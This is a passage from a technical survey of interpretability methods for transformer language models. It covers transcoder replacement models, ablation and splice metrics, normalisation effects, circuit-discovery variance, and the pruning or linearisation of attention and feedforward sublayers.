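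To analyse single prompts, Ameisen and colleagues use a local replacement model. It freezes the attention weights and normalisation divisors at their values from the original run and adds the error term back at every layer and position, so its output on that prompt exactly matches the original model's. This match is not evidence that the features are right, because the error terms would correct anything the features got wrong.

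Two scores measure how much a graph depends on its error terms. Completeness is the share of direct input to each node that comes from features or prompt tokens instead of error terms, with more weight given to nodes that influence the output more. The replacement score traces each chain back to its start and measures the share of influence that begins at a prompt token. If every link in a chain of three is 80 percent complete, the replacement score is $0.8^3$, or 51 percent. In Ameisen and colleagues' example graphs, the cross-layer transcoder scores 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. Using a separate transcoder for each layer gives almost the same completeness, 0.78, but a replacement score of only 0.37, which is consistent with its longer chains. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open software library, reports about 0.95 and 0.8 for cross-layer transcoders on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B.

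Shorter chains can obscure which sublayer does what. In one prompt about Copenhagen, the per-layer transcoders showed a path of seven similar features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version attributed the whole sequence to features in layer 1. If the original model builds up the signal over several sublayers, the replacement does not show this.

Making the same change to both models is a better test of whether they work alike. When Ameisen and colleagues did this with the local replacement model and the original, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences then grew from layer to layer. The replacement model's error terms probably contribute, because they stay frozen at their old values while the original model recomputes everything.

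### Good reconstruction and good replacement

One substitute can rebuild a sublayer's output less accurately than another yet better preserve the model's predictions. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) kept only the most active neurons of Gemma 3 4B's feedforward sublayers and compared them with transcoders. At first the neurons did worse on both measures, as they had in *Circuit Tracing*. After they trained one linear map to correct the masked output, KL divergence fell below that of the transcoders, although the reconstruction error remained much larger. They conclude that some of what transcoders learn is irrelevant to the model's behaviour. However, they trained the linear map partly on KL divergence, while standard transcoders train only on reconstruction, so the difference in objective may explain part of the advantage.

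They also compared Jacobians, the matrices that describe how a small change in the input alters each output. In layer 22, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the real sublayer's. Nearly all of that similarity came from features that each closely matched a single neuron, and the other features alone reached about 0.05. A transcoder can give roughly the right output on normal text and still respond wrongly when an experimenter changes its input, as a swap does.

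Many features also depend on the transcoder's random seed. Of the million features in one transcoder, only about 22,000 had a close match in a second transcoder trained identically except for the seed. It is risky to say that a sublayer "uses" a particular feature if retraining the transcoder would yield a different feature.

### Bridges to a weight-sparse model

Transcoders simplify activations, but each feature still connects to many others. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead trained transformers in which most weights are zero, with as few as one in 1,000 nonzero. Each neuron has only a few connections, so people can trace them. Because these models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary (dense) models of similar ability, the researchers also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing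 dense one.

Bridges connect the dense and sparse models, with one before each attention and feedforward sublayer. The encoder $f_i$ maps the dense model's residual stream $h_i^d$ to the sparse model's stream $h_i^s$, and the decoder $g_i$ maps it back. The encoder applies a linear map and keeps only the largest entries by absolute value, so a bridge resembles an SAE whose features are the entries of the sparse model's residual stream.

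The first bridge loss trains the translation, using squared error normalised for scale:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NMSE}} = \sum_i \text{NMSE}\big(f_i(h_i^d),\, h_i^s\big) + \text{NMSE}\big(g_i(h_i^s),\, h_i^d\big)$$

The other two use hybrid forward passes, which begin in one model and finish in the other. Write $S_{\ge i}$ and $D_{\ge i}$ for the sparse and dense models from sublayer $i$ to the output, and $y^d$ for the dense model's normal prediction:

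$$\mathcal{L}_{d \to s} = \sum_i \text{KL}\big(y^d,\; S_{\ge i}(f_i(h_i^d))\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{s \to d} = \sum_i \text{KL}\big(y^d,\; D_{\ge i}(g_i(h_i^s))\big)$$

These terms, together with the usual next-word loss, push the sparse model to hold equivalent information at the same depth as the dense one. If the sparse model did the same steps in a different order, a hybrid pass would skip or repeat some of them.

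Each hybrid pass switches between the dense and sparse models only once. Replacing a single dense sublayer with its sparse counterpart would take two switches, one into the sparse model and one back. A four-layer model has eight sublayers and therefore 256 possible mixtures. The hybrid losses cover only the few mixtures with a single switch, which Gao and colleagues describe as a first-order approximation to training on all of them. Low hybrid losses therefore do not guarantee that a given sublayer can be replaced on its own.

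Gao and colleagues demonstrated the bridges on a four-layer dense model of Python code. In the first test, the model had to close a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. They found a channel in the sparse model that distinguishes single from double quotes, computed how its value would change if the string had opened with the other type, and sent that change through the bridge. The dense model's probability of a single quote rose steeply. The second test used a channel that tracks whether a line began with a word such as "while", in which case the line must end with a colon. Changing this channel made the dense model more likely to write a colon after "return True", though the effect was weaker.

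Both tests show that the bridge finds a direction in the dense stream that influences the right answer, but not that the dense model computes the quote type in the same steps as the sparse one. The intervention would work equally well if the dense model computed that direction in different steps. Gao and colleagues chose both channels by hand and call the results preliminary.

### What a bad splice can mean

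A perfect substitute does no damage even in a sublayer that the model cannot do without. The rise in loss after a splice is therefore no measure of dependence. It combines the size and direction of the reconstruction error with the model's sensitivity to errors at that point. Ablating the same sublayer helps to separate them, as in these invented cases:

| Loss added by zero ablation | Loss added by the splice | Loss recovered | Likely reading |
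|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 0.10 | 95% | The model depends on the sublayer, and the substitute supplies most of what it needs |
| 0.12 | 0.10 | 17% | The model hardly depends on the sublayer, and the substitute adds little |
| 2.00 | 1.50 | 25% | The model depends on the sublayer, and the substitute is poor |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | −400% | The substitute's output is worse than no output |

The first two splices do equal damage, although one sublayer matters far more than the other. Low reconstruction error also does not show that the features capture something the model learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* found that SAEs often reconstruct the activations of randomly initialised Pythia models about as well as those of trained ones, even though the random models have learned nothing.

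*Circuit-Diff* (2026) describes a bad splice whose cause is known. It edited a model's weights to change one fact but kept the transcoder trained on the original model. On prompts about the edited fact, the median replacement score fell by about 0.3, while completeness fell by only 0.06 because the error terms accounted for what the transcoder could no longer reproduce. On prompts about related facts that the edit left alone, neither score changed much. Someone who saw only the first group of prompts might conclude that the model had come to depend more on its feedforward sublayers, when in fact the transcoder was out of date. Further training on general Wikipedia text did not restore the score.

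## Comparing sublayers fairly

The effect of a mask or swap, like that of a splice, depends on both the size of the change and the model's sensitivity to it. Even if a researcher keeps 10 percent of the neurons in every layer, the size of the change still varies from layer to layer.

### Equal shares, unequal disturbances

The relative disturbance is the size of the change divided by the size of the residual stream:

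$$\rho = \frac{\lVert \tilde{o} - o \rVert}{\lVert x \rVert} = \frac{\lVert \tilde{o} - o \rVert}{\lVert o \rVert} \cdot \frac{\lVert o \rVert}{\lVert x \rVert}$$

Here $x$ is the stream just after the sublayer has added its output $o$. The first factor is small if a few neurons produce most of the output, because the mask then drops little. The second is small if the sublayer's output is short compared with the stream. Suppose a mask changes sublayer A's output by 20 percent of its length, and that output is 0.1 times as long as the stream. Then $\rho = 0.02$. If the same mask changes sublayer B's output by 50 percent, and that output is 0.4 times as long as the stream, then $\rho = 0.20$. The measure also allows comparisons between attention and feedforward sublayers, which mask percentages don't, because 10 percent of positions is not comparable to 10 percent of neurons.

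Dividing by the length of the stream makes sense because the next sublayer reads a normalised copy of it. Many models use RMSNorm, which *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) writes as

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{\text{rms}(x)}, \qquad \text{rms}(x) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\lVert x \rVert^2 + \epsilon}$$

with a learned weight $\gamma$ for each of the $d$ entries. Doubling $x$ leaves the result unchanged except for the tiny constant $\epsilon$, which, according to *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), alters the normalisation by less than one part in a billion in the models it examines. Gemma-2 models also normalise each sublayer's output before adding it to the stream. If a mask merely shortens the output there, the normalisation undoes the change, so $\rho$ has to be measured after that step.

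Now suppose the masks produce these KL divergences:

| Sublayer | Relative disturbance $\rho$ | KL divergence | KL / $\rho^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.01 | 25 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1.25 |

Relative to the squared disturbance, the model is 20 times as sensitive at A as at B. B looks five times as important because its disturbance was ten times as large. With a disturbance of 0.02, B's KL divergence would be about 0.0005.

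The square comes from the shape of KL divergence, which is zero when nothing changes and never negative. An undisturbed model therefore sits at the bottom of a curve, where the slope is zero and the curvature determines how fast it rises. If $\Delta\ell$ is the change in the logits and $P$ the original distribution, then for small changes

$$\text{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Var}_P(\Delta\ell)$$

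Small logit changes are proportional to the disturbance, so doubling the disturbance quadruples their variance and roughly quadruples the KL divergence. With two equally likely tokens, raising one logit by 0.1 gives a KL divergence of 0.00125, and raising it by 0.2 gives 0.0050. Raising it by 4 gives 1.33, whereas the formula predicts 2.0, so the rule fails for large changes. An experimenter can test whether the rule holds by inserting only half of the change, $o + \tfrac{1}{2}(\tilde{o} - o)$, and checking whether the KL divergence falls to about a quarter. The logit difference can move in either direction and changes roughly in proportion to $\rho$, so it should be divided by $\rho$.

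An engineer who plans to apply this exact mask should still use the raw KL divergence and protect B. The last column estimates only how sensitive the model is at each point, not how much it depends on the sublayer.

### Matched controls

A common control keeps the same share of neurons but picks them at random. The selection rule usually beats this control, partly because a random mask makes a much larger change. In the earlier example with eight neurons, keeping the two largest activations dropped 2.3 percent of the squared size, while keeping two at random would drop 75 percent on average. The random mask would therefore do more damage even if damage depended only on the size of the change.

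To match the size, the random error must have length $\lVert \tilde{o} - o \rVert$. As with autoencoder errors, its direction should vary as real activations do. One way to get such an error is to take the difference between the sublayer's outputs on two unrelated prompts and rescale it to that length. Suppose this error gives a KL divergence of 0.01 at both A and B. The mask at A then did no more harm than a realistic random change of the same size, so the high sensitivity there is little evidence about the neurons the mask dropped. At B, the mask did five times as much harm as the random error, which suggests that the dropped neurons carried something the output depends on.

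A dense run through the same code reveals effects that sparsity does not cause. Ren, Sun and colleagues (2026) included one in their study of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, *Understanding Sparse Attention Selectivity in Long-Context Foundation Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*. They split each prompt into blocks of 128 tokens and discarded 25, 50 or 75 percent of the blocks. Each prompt contained three cards, one with the label of the correct answer, one with the label of a wrong answer and one with only filler. They forced the model's attention to include either the wrong-label card or the filler card, kept the number of visible blocks the same, and measured how far the log-probability margin moved towards the wrong answer.

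On a retrieval task, the wrong label moved Qwen3-8B's margin by 4.09 logits when sparse attention discarded a quarter of the blocks, and by 4.48 in a dense run with the same prompts, card orders and scoring. Sparse attention slightly reduced the label's influence, by 0.39 logits on these figures and by 0.31 in the main results for the same setting. Without the dense run, the 4.09-logit shift could be mistaken for harm done by sparse attention.

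The sparse and dense runs are not perfectly matched. When the model answers, only one card is visible in the sparse runs, while all three are visible in the dense run, including the one with the correct label. Competition between labels may therefore explain part of the difference. Two implementations of dense attention that should agree exactly also differed by 0.044 logits on average. Most of the reported effects are far larger, but two of those for Qwen3-8B on SciFact, a claim-checking task, are only +0.08 and −0.08. According to the paper's main text, the dense run used the modified code, but according to its appendix, it used the standard code. If the appendix is right, the numerical gap between implementations is part of every comparison.

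Ren and colleagues used two further checks that are easy to reuse in other experiments. In tests on four models, they recorded which blocks the model had selected and then forced it to use the same selection, and no predicted answer changed. They also blocked all attention between one card and the rest of the prompt, and the card's influence fell from 4.48 logits to zero. The result had to be zero, because nothing on an isolated card can reach the answer. It confirms that the masking code works, but it isn't direct evidence of how sparse attention loses information, as they take it to be.

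### Components that set the scale

Normalisation can make a sublayer look essential even if its output contains no information about the prompt. Suppose the stream has 768 entries, of which one is always 100 and the others have size 1. The root mean square is about 3.7, so normalisation divides every entry by about 3.7. If an experimenter zeroes the sublayer that writes the 100, the root mean square falls to about 1, and later sublayers receive the other entries at about 3.7 times their size in training. Replacing the sublayer's output with its mean would keep the 100 in place and avoid this change in scale.

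Real models contain such values. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) set the extreme values in LLaMA2-7B to zero at the layer where they first appear, and perplexity on Wikipedia text became infinite. Setting the same values to their means instead gave a perplexity of 5.47. As a control, the paper zeroed an equal number of activations of about median size, but this matched only the number of values changed, not the size of the change. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that a token with such values has a nearly constant hidden state across layers and inputs, which is consistent with the mean being a harmless replacement. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) points out that the pattern may not hold in every architecture, so both replacements are worth running on the model under study.

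Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, argue that models use these large values to rescale everything else. Some of them occur in the same few entries on almost every token. The learned weights $\gamma$ for those entries can be as low as 0.006, compared with an average of about 1, so later sublayers receive little of the large values directly and feel them mainly through the divisor. To test the idea, Qiu and colleagues trained models with 2 billion parameters under various restrictions:

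| Change to the model | Largest activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Activations capped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Activations capped at 100 | – | training diverged |
| Normalisation replaced by an entry-by-entry function | 73 | 2.216 |
| Learned gates on attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Learned gates on attention and after normalisation | 430 | 1.951 |

The gates give the model another way to rescale its activations, and a model trained with them reaches a lower loss while its extreme activations are much smaller. So even when a trained model depends heavily on a huge constant, training can replace that constant with something else.

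Large constants also distort the relative disturbance. In the example above, the stream has length 104 with the constant and about 28 without it, so a change of length 2 in the ordinary entries gives $\rho = 0.02$ with the constant and $\rho = 0.07$ without it. If the next sublayer's weight on the constant entry is 0.006, its input comes almost entirely from the ordinary entries, and 0.07 is the better figure. Measuring both the change and the stream after normalisation, including the weights $\gamma$, gives this value automatically.

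An attention sublayer can play a similar role. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposed the weight matrices of a four-layer language model into simple parts that each read one direction and write another. On the prompt "< u , v", the model predicts ">" with probability 0.547. Removing all but one of the parts identified in the output matrix of layer 3 attention lowered this only to 0.498. Removing the remaining part, which acts like a constant bias, essentially destroyed the prediction. Bushnaq and colleagues think this is probably because the part sets the typical size of activations, since it strongly affects many later components. An experimenter who zeroed the whole sublayer would see the prediction collapse and might conclude that layer 3 attention finds the open bracket.

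By contrast, removing the output parts of layer 2 attention at the final position lowered the probability to 0.02 and shifted the model towards other closing brackets, so this sublayer does help to identify which bracket is open. Keeping its own bias-like part did not preserve the prediction in a harsher test, which also disabled supposedly unimportant parts in the most damaging combination.

Freezing the normalisation divisors gives a more direct test of scale. The experimenter removes the component twice, once as usual and once with every later divisor held at its value from the unaltered run. If the damage largely disappears when the divisors are frozen, the component mattered mainly because it set the scale.

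### Measures, prompts and seeds

Many studies divide the effect of an intervention by the model's normal effect on the task, which can make a small error look large when the normal effect is small. Suppose changing a noun from plural to singular moves the model's preference between verb forms by 0.50, and by 0.45 when only a selected circuit (a subset of connections between components) responds to the change. The circuit misses 0.05, or 10 percent of the effect. On another prompt, the figures are 0.01 and 0.06. The absolute gap is again 0.05, but the relative error is 500 percent.

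*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) reports this pattern in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. On one prompt, a circuit of 31 connections had a relative error of 0.267, and adding more connections raised it to around 80. Relative errors tended to be worst on prompts where the full model's effect was close to zero, while absolute errors tended to be larger where that effect was large. Averaging the effects over prompts before dividing avoids most of the problem. The ratio KL/$\rho^2$ has the same problem when the disturbance is very small.

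Effects also vary from prompt to prompt. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) reports that in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's exact effect across prompts was often about half its mean. At that ratio, an average over 100 prompts has a standard error of about 5 percent of the mean. If two sublayers' effects differ by 10 percent and their errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 7 percent with 100 prompts, which is too large to rank them reliably, and about 3.5 percent with 400. For fast gradient estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, in which case they need at least four times as many prompts for the same precision.

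To see how this affects the final selection, Méloux and colleagues repeated the search on 100 bootstrap samples, drawn with replacement from the original prompts. They measured agreement by the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The index averaged 0.561 across models and tasks for the bootstrap samples, compared with 0.790 for newly generated datasets and 0.799 for paraphrased prompts. A bootstrap sample contains only about 63 percent of the distinct prompts, which may partly explain the lower agreement.

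Search settings can matter even more. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two versions of the same gradient method found circuits of 28 and 10 connections for a task about comparing years. The circuits had almost the same error, 0.19 and 0.20, but shared only three connections, a Jaccard index of 0.086. Méloux and colleagues suggest taking at least 100 bootstrap samples and calling a circuit stable only if the average index is above 0.8, a threshold they describe as tentative. A ranking of 24 sublayers is probably more stable than a selection from thousands of connections, but its stability is still worth checking.

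Part of the estimation noise comes from how the gradient method follows an activation between two prompts. The usual version averages the gradient along the path and multiplies it by the total change in the activation. Suppose the activation rises from 0 to 1 in the first half of the path, where the gradient is 1, and then stays constant while the gradient is 0. The usual score is 0.5, although the activation contributed 1. Wu and colleagues instead multiply the gradient at each step by the change in that step and add up the results, which gives 1 here. Their circuits were at least as stable under resampling as those from the usual version.

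Better estimates do not remove differences between templates, the sentence patterns that researchers fill in to make prompts. When Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each subject–verb agreement prompt in GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two groups by template, with almost no overlap between them. The 0.799 for paraphrases may not conflict with this result, because Méloux and colleagues compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, and averaging can hide such groups. In weight-sparse models, circuits for different templates overlapped more as the weights became sparser, but so did circuits for unrelated tasks, so sparsity did not clearly solve the problem.

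Repeated runs on one prompt are not independent evidence. Ren and colleagues tested 64 items with four label assignments and six card orders each, for a total of 1,536 runs. They averaged the runs for each item before resampling the items. Treating all the runs as independent could have made their confidence intervals almost five times too narrow. They found no consistent direction in three preregistered tests pooled across models and tasks, possibly because positive and negative effects cancelled out. The significant results come from separate analyses that they label exploratory.

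Random masks and sampled errors make results vary with the seed. A strict selection rule can easily produce agreement between seeds. *Certified Circuits* (2026) keeps a component of an image model only if it appears often enough across 1,000 random deletion masks. Its circuits had an average overlap of 0.973 over 40 seeds. The paper describes this stability as a result of how the method works, so it is not independent evidence that the circuits are correct.

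### A benchmark for localisation methods

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) compares methods of finding important components using the same tasks. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used it. The circuit tasks are the name-completion task IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. The four models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B. Entrants search for circuits on public data, and the organisers test those circuits on hidden prompts, which for IOI contain new names and objects.

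Each method supplies circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1 to 50 percent of the model. The benchmark overwrites everything outside the circuit with activations from a contrasting prompt and computes $f$, the normalised recovery of the logit difference, which is 1 for the full model and 0 for an empty circuit. It then computes two overall scores, the area under the curve of $f$ against circuit size, where higher is better, and the area between that curve and 1, where lower is better. A circuit that leaves out components opposing the right answer can have an $f$ above 1, which raises the first score but counts against the circuit in the second. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the best first score was 2.43. A circuit with an $f$ above 1 performs the task more strongly than the model does, so it describes the model poorly.

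On the second score for the same task, where lower is better, a random ranking got 0.75. A gradient method got 0.29 when it substituted mean activations and 0.03 when it substituted activations from contrasting prompts. However, the benchmark also tests circuits with contrasting prompts, which favours the version that ranked components with them. The order was reversed on InterpBench, a model with a known circuit. Higher is better there, and the method scored 0.78 with means and 0.73 with contrasting prompts, compared with 0.44 for random selection.

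One team discarded connections whose effect changed sign between bootstrap samples and combined this with other selection rules. The combined method scored 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 small, slightly better than the gradient method. On multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1-8B it did worse, scoring 0.45 against 0.09 for the simple method, though that task has only 110 training prompts and 50 hidden test prompts. MIB also compares circuits that keep the same number of connections, even if removing the rest disturbs the model by different amounts, so its scores don't separate sensitivity from the size of the change.

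### A protocol

The following procedure ranks the 24 sublayers of GPT-2 small on one task. With 400 prompts, steps 4 to 7 take about 170,000 short forward passes, not counting the runs with frozen divisors.

1. Write ten prompt templates with 50 prompts each, and set two templates aside. Choose the output measure before running anything: KL divergence for the whole output, or the logit difference for one particular answer.
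2. Run the unaltered model normally and again through the intervention code with 100 percent kept. Treat any difference as the numerical floor, and ignore effects that are not well above it.
3. Record every sublayer's output on a separate set of prompts, to compute means and to supply differences for the random errors.
4. Replace each sublayer's output with zero and with its mean. Where zero does far more damage, repeat both replacements with the normalisation divisors frozen.
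5. Mask each sublayer with 50, 20, 10, 5 and 2 percent kept. In attention sublayers, apply these shares to positions and always keep at least one. Record the KL divergence and $\rho$ for every prompt, measuring $\rho$ on the normalised input of the next sublayer. Compare the sublayers at 10 percent kept, then at a common disturbance such as $\rho = 0.05$ if the masks reach it.
6. At 10 percent kept, run five random masks and five random errors of the same size as the real change.
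7. Insert half of the real change. If the KL divergence does not fall to about a quarter, don't divide by $\rho^2$, and compare sublayers only at equal disturbance.
8. Resample the templates, and the prompts within them, 1,000 times, using the same sample for every sublayer. For each pair of sublayers, report how often the order stays the same.
9. Repeat the comparison on the two templates set aside and, if one is available, on a copy of the model trained from another seed.

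## What models lose without attention or feedforward sublayers

Most of the evidence about whole sublayers in models with billions of parameters comes from efficiency research. Engineers want to delete sublayers permanently, so they remove several at once and check whether the model still answers benchmark questions. Deleting a sublayer is the same as zero ablation at every token position.

### Eight of each kind

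He, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters in Transformers?*, deleted attention sublayers, feedforward sublayers and whole layers without retraining. They averaged accuracy over eight sets of short questions, on which guessing would score about 37.5 percent.

| Model | Intact | 8 attention deleted | 8 feedforward deleted | 8 whole layers deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (32 layers) | 70.3 | 69.8 | 53.4 | 58.6 |
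| Llama-2-13B (40 layers) | 68.2 | 68.1 | 61.9 | 60.7 |
| Llama-2-70B (80 layers) | 73.9 | 73.7 | 72.5 | 67.7 |

Removing eight feedforward sublayers lowers Mistral-7B's score by 16.9 points, about half of its margin over guessing, while removing eight attention sublayers lowers it by 0.5. The difference looks small in Llama-2-70B only because eight is a tenth of the model's sublayers of each kind. It scores 73.8 without 32 of its attention sublayers and 55.7 without 32 of its feedforward sublayers. *Attention Is All You Need but You Don't Need All of It* (2024) removed a third of the attention sublayers from Llama-2-13B and found an average drop of 0.9 percent on a different set of benchmarks.

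Feedforward sublayers are larger than attention sublayers, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair. In LLaMA-7B, a feedforward sublayer has about 135 million parameters and an attention sublayer about 67 million (Saikumar and Varghese, 2025, *Data-Free Pruning of Self-Attention Layers in LLMs*). The ratio is similar in Llama-2-13B, so deleting 16 attention sublayers removes about as many parameters as deleting eight feedforward sublayers. The model scores 66.1 without the 16 attention sublayers and 61.9 without the eight feedforward sublayers, so size does not account for the difference.

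The damage from deleting feedforward sublayers depends heavily on which ones are deleted. In He and colleagues' tests, Mistral-7B did better without eight whole layers than without eight feedforward sublayers, even though deleting whole layers also removes their attention sublayers. They ranked layers and sublayers separately, so the two deletions were probably at different depths. Results differ more between studies. With four feedforward sublayers deleted, He and colleagues' Mistral-7B scored 61.7 on MMLU, compared with 62.5 for the intact model. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Siddiqui and colleagues in which deleting four lowered the same model's score from above 60 to below 30, close to what guessing would produce.

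### A score computed without deleting anything

He and colleagues chose what to delete by comparing the residual stream before and after each sublayer:

$$S = 1 - \frac{X \cdot Y}{\lVert X \rVert\,\lVert Y \rVert}, \qquad Y = X + \text{sublayer output}$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity of $X$ and $Y$. They calculated $S$ once from 256 passages of ordinary text and deleted the sublayers with the lowest scores. If the output is at right angles to $X$ and $r$ times as long, the score is

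$$S = 1 - \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r^2}} \approx \frac{r^2}{2}$$

An output 0.3 times as long as the stream then scores 0.042, and one 0.08 times as long scores 0.003.

The score $S$ is a proxy for the effect of removing a sublayer because it is computed from the unaltered run. It measures how far the sublayer rotates the residual stream, whereas an intervention measures how the prediction changes without that rotation. When the sublayer's output is short, $S$ is roughly half the square of $\rho$, the relative disturbance that zero ablation would cause. $S$ does not account for the model's sensitivity to that disturbance, so a sublayer that writes a short vector gets a low score even if the answer depends on the vector's direction.

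A sublayer can also score zero with a long output if that output points the same way as $X$, because the stream then gets longer without changing direction. Normalisation removes this extra length from the next sublayer's input, but later sublayers' outputs will be smaller relative to the stream. Doubling the stream's length would halve the relative weight of the next addition.

He and colleagues tested how well the score picks removable sublayers by comparing it with other rules for deleting attention in Mistral-7B. The figures are averages over four benchmarks, on which the intact model scores 67.0.

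| Rule for choosing attention sublayers | 4 deleted | 8 deleted | 12 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 61.5 | 49.6 | 39.4 |
| Deepest first | 66.9 | 66.9 | 61.5 |
| Lowest $S$ | 67.0 | 66.9 | 64.8 |

The score does far better than chance, so it agrees with the intervention to that extent. But up to eight deletions, it does no better than deleting sublayers from the last layer backwards, which requires no measurement. It does better only at twelve. The random rows also show that attention sublayers are not interchangeable, since eight random deletions lose more than 17 points.

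He et al. also tried recalculating $S$ after each deletion, which should lead to better choices because deleting a sublayer changes the stream that later ones receive. But with eight sublayers deleted, the average was 62.1, compared with 66.9 when they calculated $S$ only once, which gives more reason for doubt. They call the two procedures comparable, which is fair for four deletions (66.5 and 67.0) but not for eight.

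In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) tested a related proxy for damage, the relative length of the change a layer makes to the residual stream. For each layer, they compared this length with the accuracy lost on two benchmarks when they removed a component there. The correlation was 0.547 in Qwen3.5-0.8B and 0.265 in Falcon-H1-0.5B, so the proxy accounted for about 30 and 7 percent of the variance in damage. In Qwen, the first layer changes the stream far more than any other and is the second most harmful to remove, so it may contribute much of the correlation.

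### Why late attention scores low

Saikumar and Varghese measured the length of each attention output relative to the residual stream it is added to in the 40-layer LLaMA-13B. The ratio was about 1.4 in the first layer, 0.4 to 0.5 in the next three, and 0.3 in layers 5 to 16. It stayed below 0.15 after layer 22 and was about 0.08 in the last layer. If these outputs were at right angles to the stream, $S$ would fall from 0.42 in the first layer to 0.003 in the last.

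They explain the decline with an "attention suppression hypothesis", in which late attention sublayers learn during pretraining to suppress their own output. The ratio is weak evidence for this, because it would also fall if attention outputs kept their length while the stream grew. They also argue that a cosine similarity near 1 means the output must be near zero, but a large output parallel to the stream could also give a similarity near 1.

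*Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the first group, reports that attention already looks redundant in randomly initialised models. These models have not learned any skills, so the result can only reflect how little attention changes the residual stream. It is evidence against pretraining producing the whole effect. The paper attributes the redundancy to sparse attention patterns, token vectors that have become too similar to one another, and attention outputs that are small in magnitude. The 2024 paper had tracked the scores through the training of MAP-Neo-7B. Feedforward scores gradually rose, while attention scores stayed lower throughout and changed slowly.

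If late attention sublayers are weak, their weights might reveal it without any text. Saikumar and Varghese rank each attention sublayer by

$$m = \lVert W_Q W_K^{\top} \rVert_F$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ produce the queries and keys, and the norm is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. When $m$ is very small, every query matches every key about equally, and the attention weights are nearly uniform. With 13 of 40 attention sublayers deleted by this ranking, LLaMA-13B had a perplexity of 6.31 on Wikipedia text, compared with 7.00 for a ranking based on sample text. In Llama-2-13B the figures were 5.80 and 5.76.

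The ranking's results are stronger than the argument for it. Uniform attention still outputs the average of the value vectors, and the derivation gets a near-zero score only because it first subtracts that shared average. In the common-cause models described earlier, a plain average over certain positions was the useful computation, so a sublayer with weak matching may still be useful.

### A linear map in place of attention

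Deletion removes everything a sublayer writes, including parts that a much simpler operation could supply. Erdogan, Tonin and Cevher (2025), in *Efficient Large Language Model Inference with Neural Block Linearization*, replace the attention output $y$ at each position with a linear function of the sublayer's input $x$ at the same position:

$$\hat{y} = Wx + b, \qquad W = C_{yx}C_{xx}^{-1}, \qquad b = \mathbb{E}[y] - W\,\mathbb{E}[x]$$

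Here $C_{xx}$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs and $C_{yx}$ contains the covariances between outputs and inputs. These formulas give the linear map with the smallest mean squared error, so fitting it uses 256 text passages but no gradient training.

Setting $W$ to zero turns the linear map into mean ablation, and setting $b$ to zero as well turns it into deletion. Suppose one entry of the output has mean 3 and variance 1, and its correlation with the best linear prediction is 0.9. Deletion has a mean squared error of $3^2 + 1 = 10$, mean ablation has an error of 1, and the linear map has an error of $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$.

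Unlike linear attention, this map cannot move information between positions. It can only use what is already in the token's own vector, though earlier attention sublayers may have put it there. The next table uses the score $S$ to compare the map with deletion on eight short benchmarks, seven of them also used by He and colleagues. The 70-billion-parameter model ran with its weights compressed to 4 bits.

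| Model | Attention sublayers replaced | Deleted | Linear map | Intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 8 of 32 | 69.4 | 70.0 | 70.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 16 of 32 | 52.9 | 58.8 | 70.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 of 32 | 55.2 | 62.5 | 70.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 48 of 80 | 70.4 | 71.3 | 76.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 54 of 80 | 48.3 | 65.4 | 76.0 |

The map helps most when deleting the same sublayers would seriously damage the model. With 54 sublayers replaced in the largest model, it recovers 17.1 of the 27.7 points lost by deleting them. Much of that loss may therefore come from something other than losing access to other tokens in those sublayers. Without a comparison that substitutes only the mean, it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from $b$ and how much from $W$.

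The two columns also differ in which sublayers were replaced. Erdogan and colleagues choose the sublayers whose outputs correlate most strongly with their inputs. In a separate comparison using the linear map, this rule gave more reliable results than $S$, so some of the advantage comes from the choice of sublayers rather than from what replaces them.

Linear maps preserved much less of the model's performance when they replaced whole layers, including the feedforward sublayers, than when they replaced only attention sublayers. Mistral-7B scored 70.0 with eight attention sublayers linearised, 59.4 with eight whole layers linearised, and 56.2 with eight whole layers deleted. This fits the view that a linear function of the residual stream can reproduce attention sublayers better than feedforward sublayers.

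### Long prompts and arithmetic

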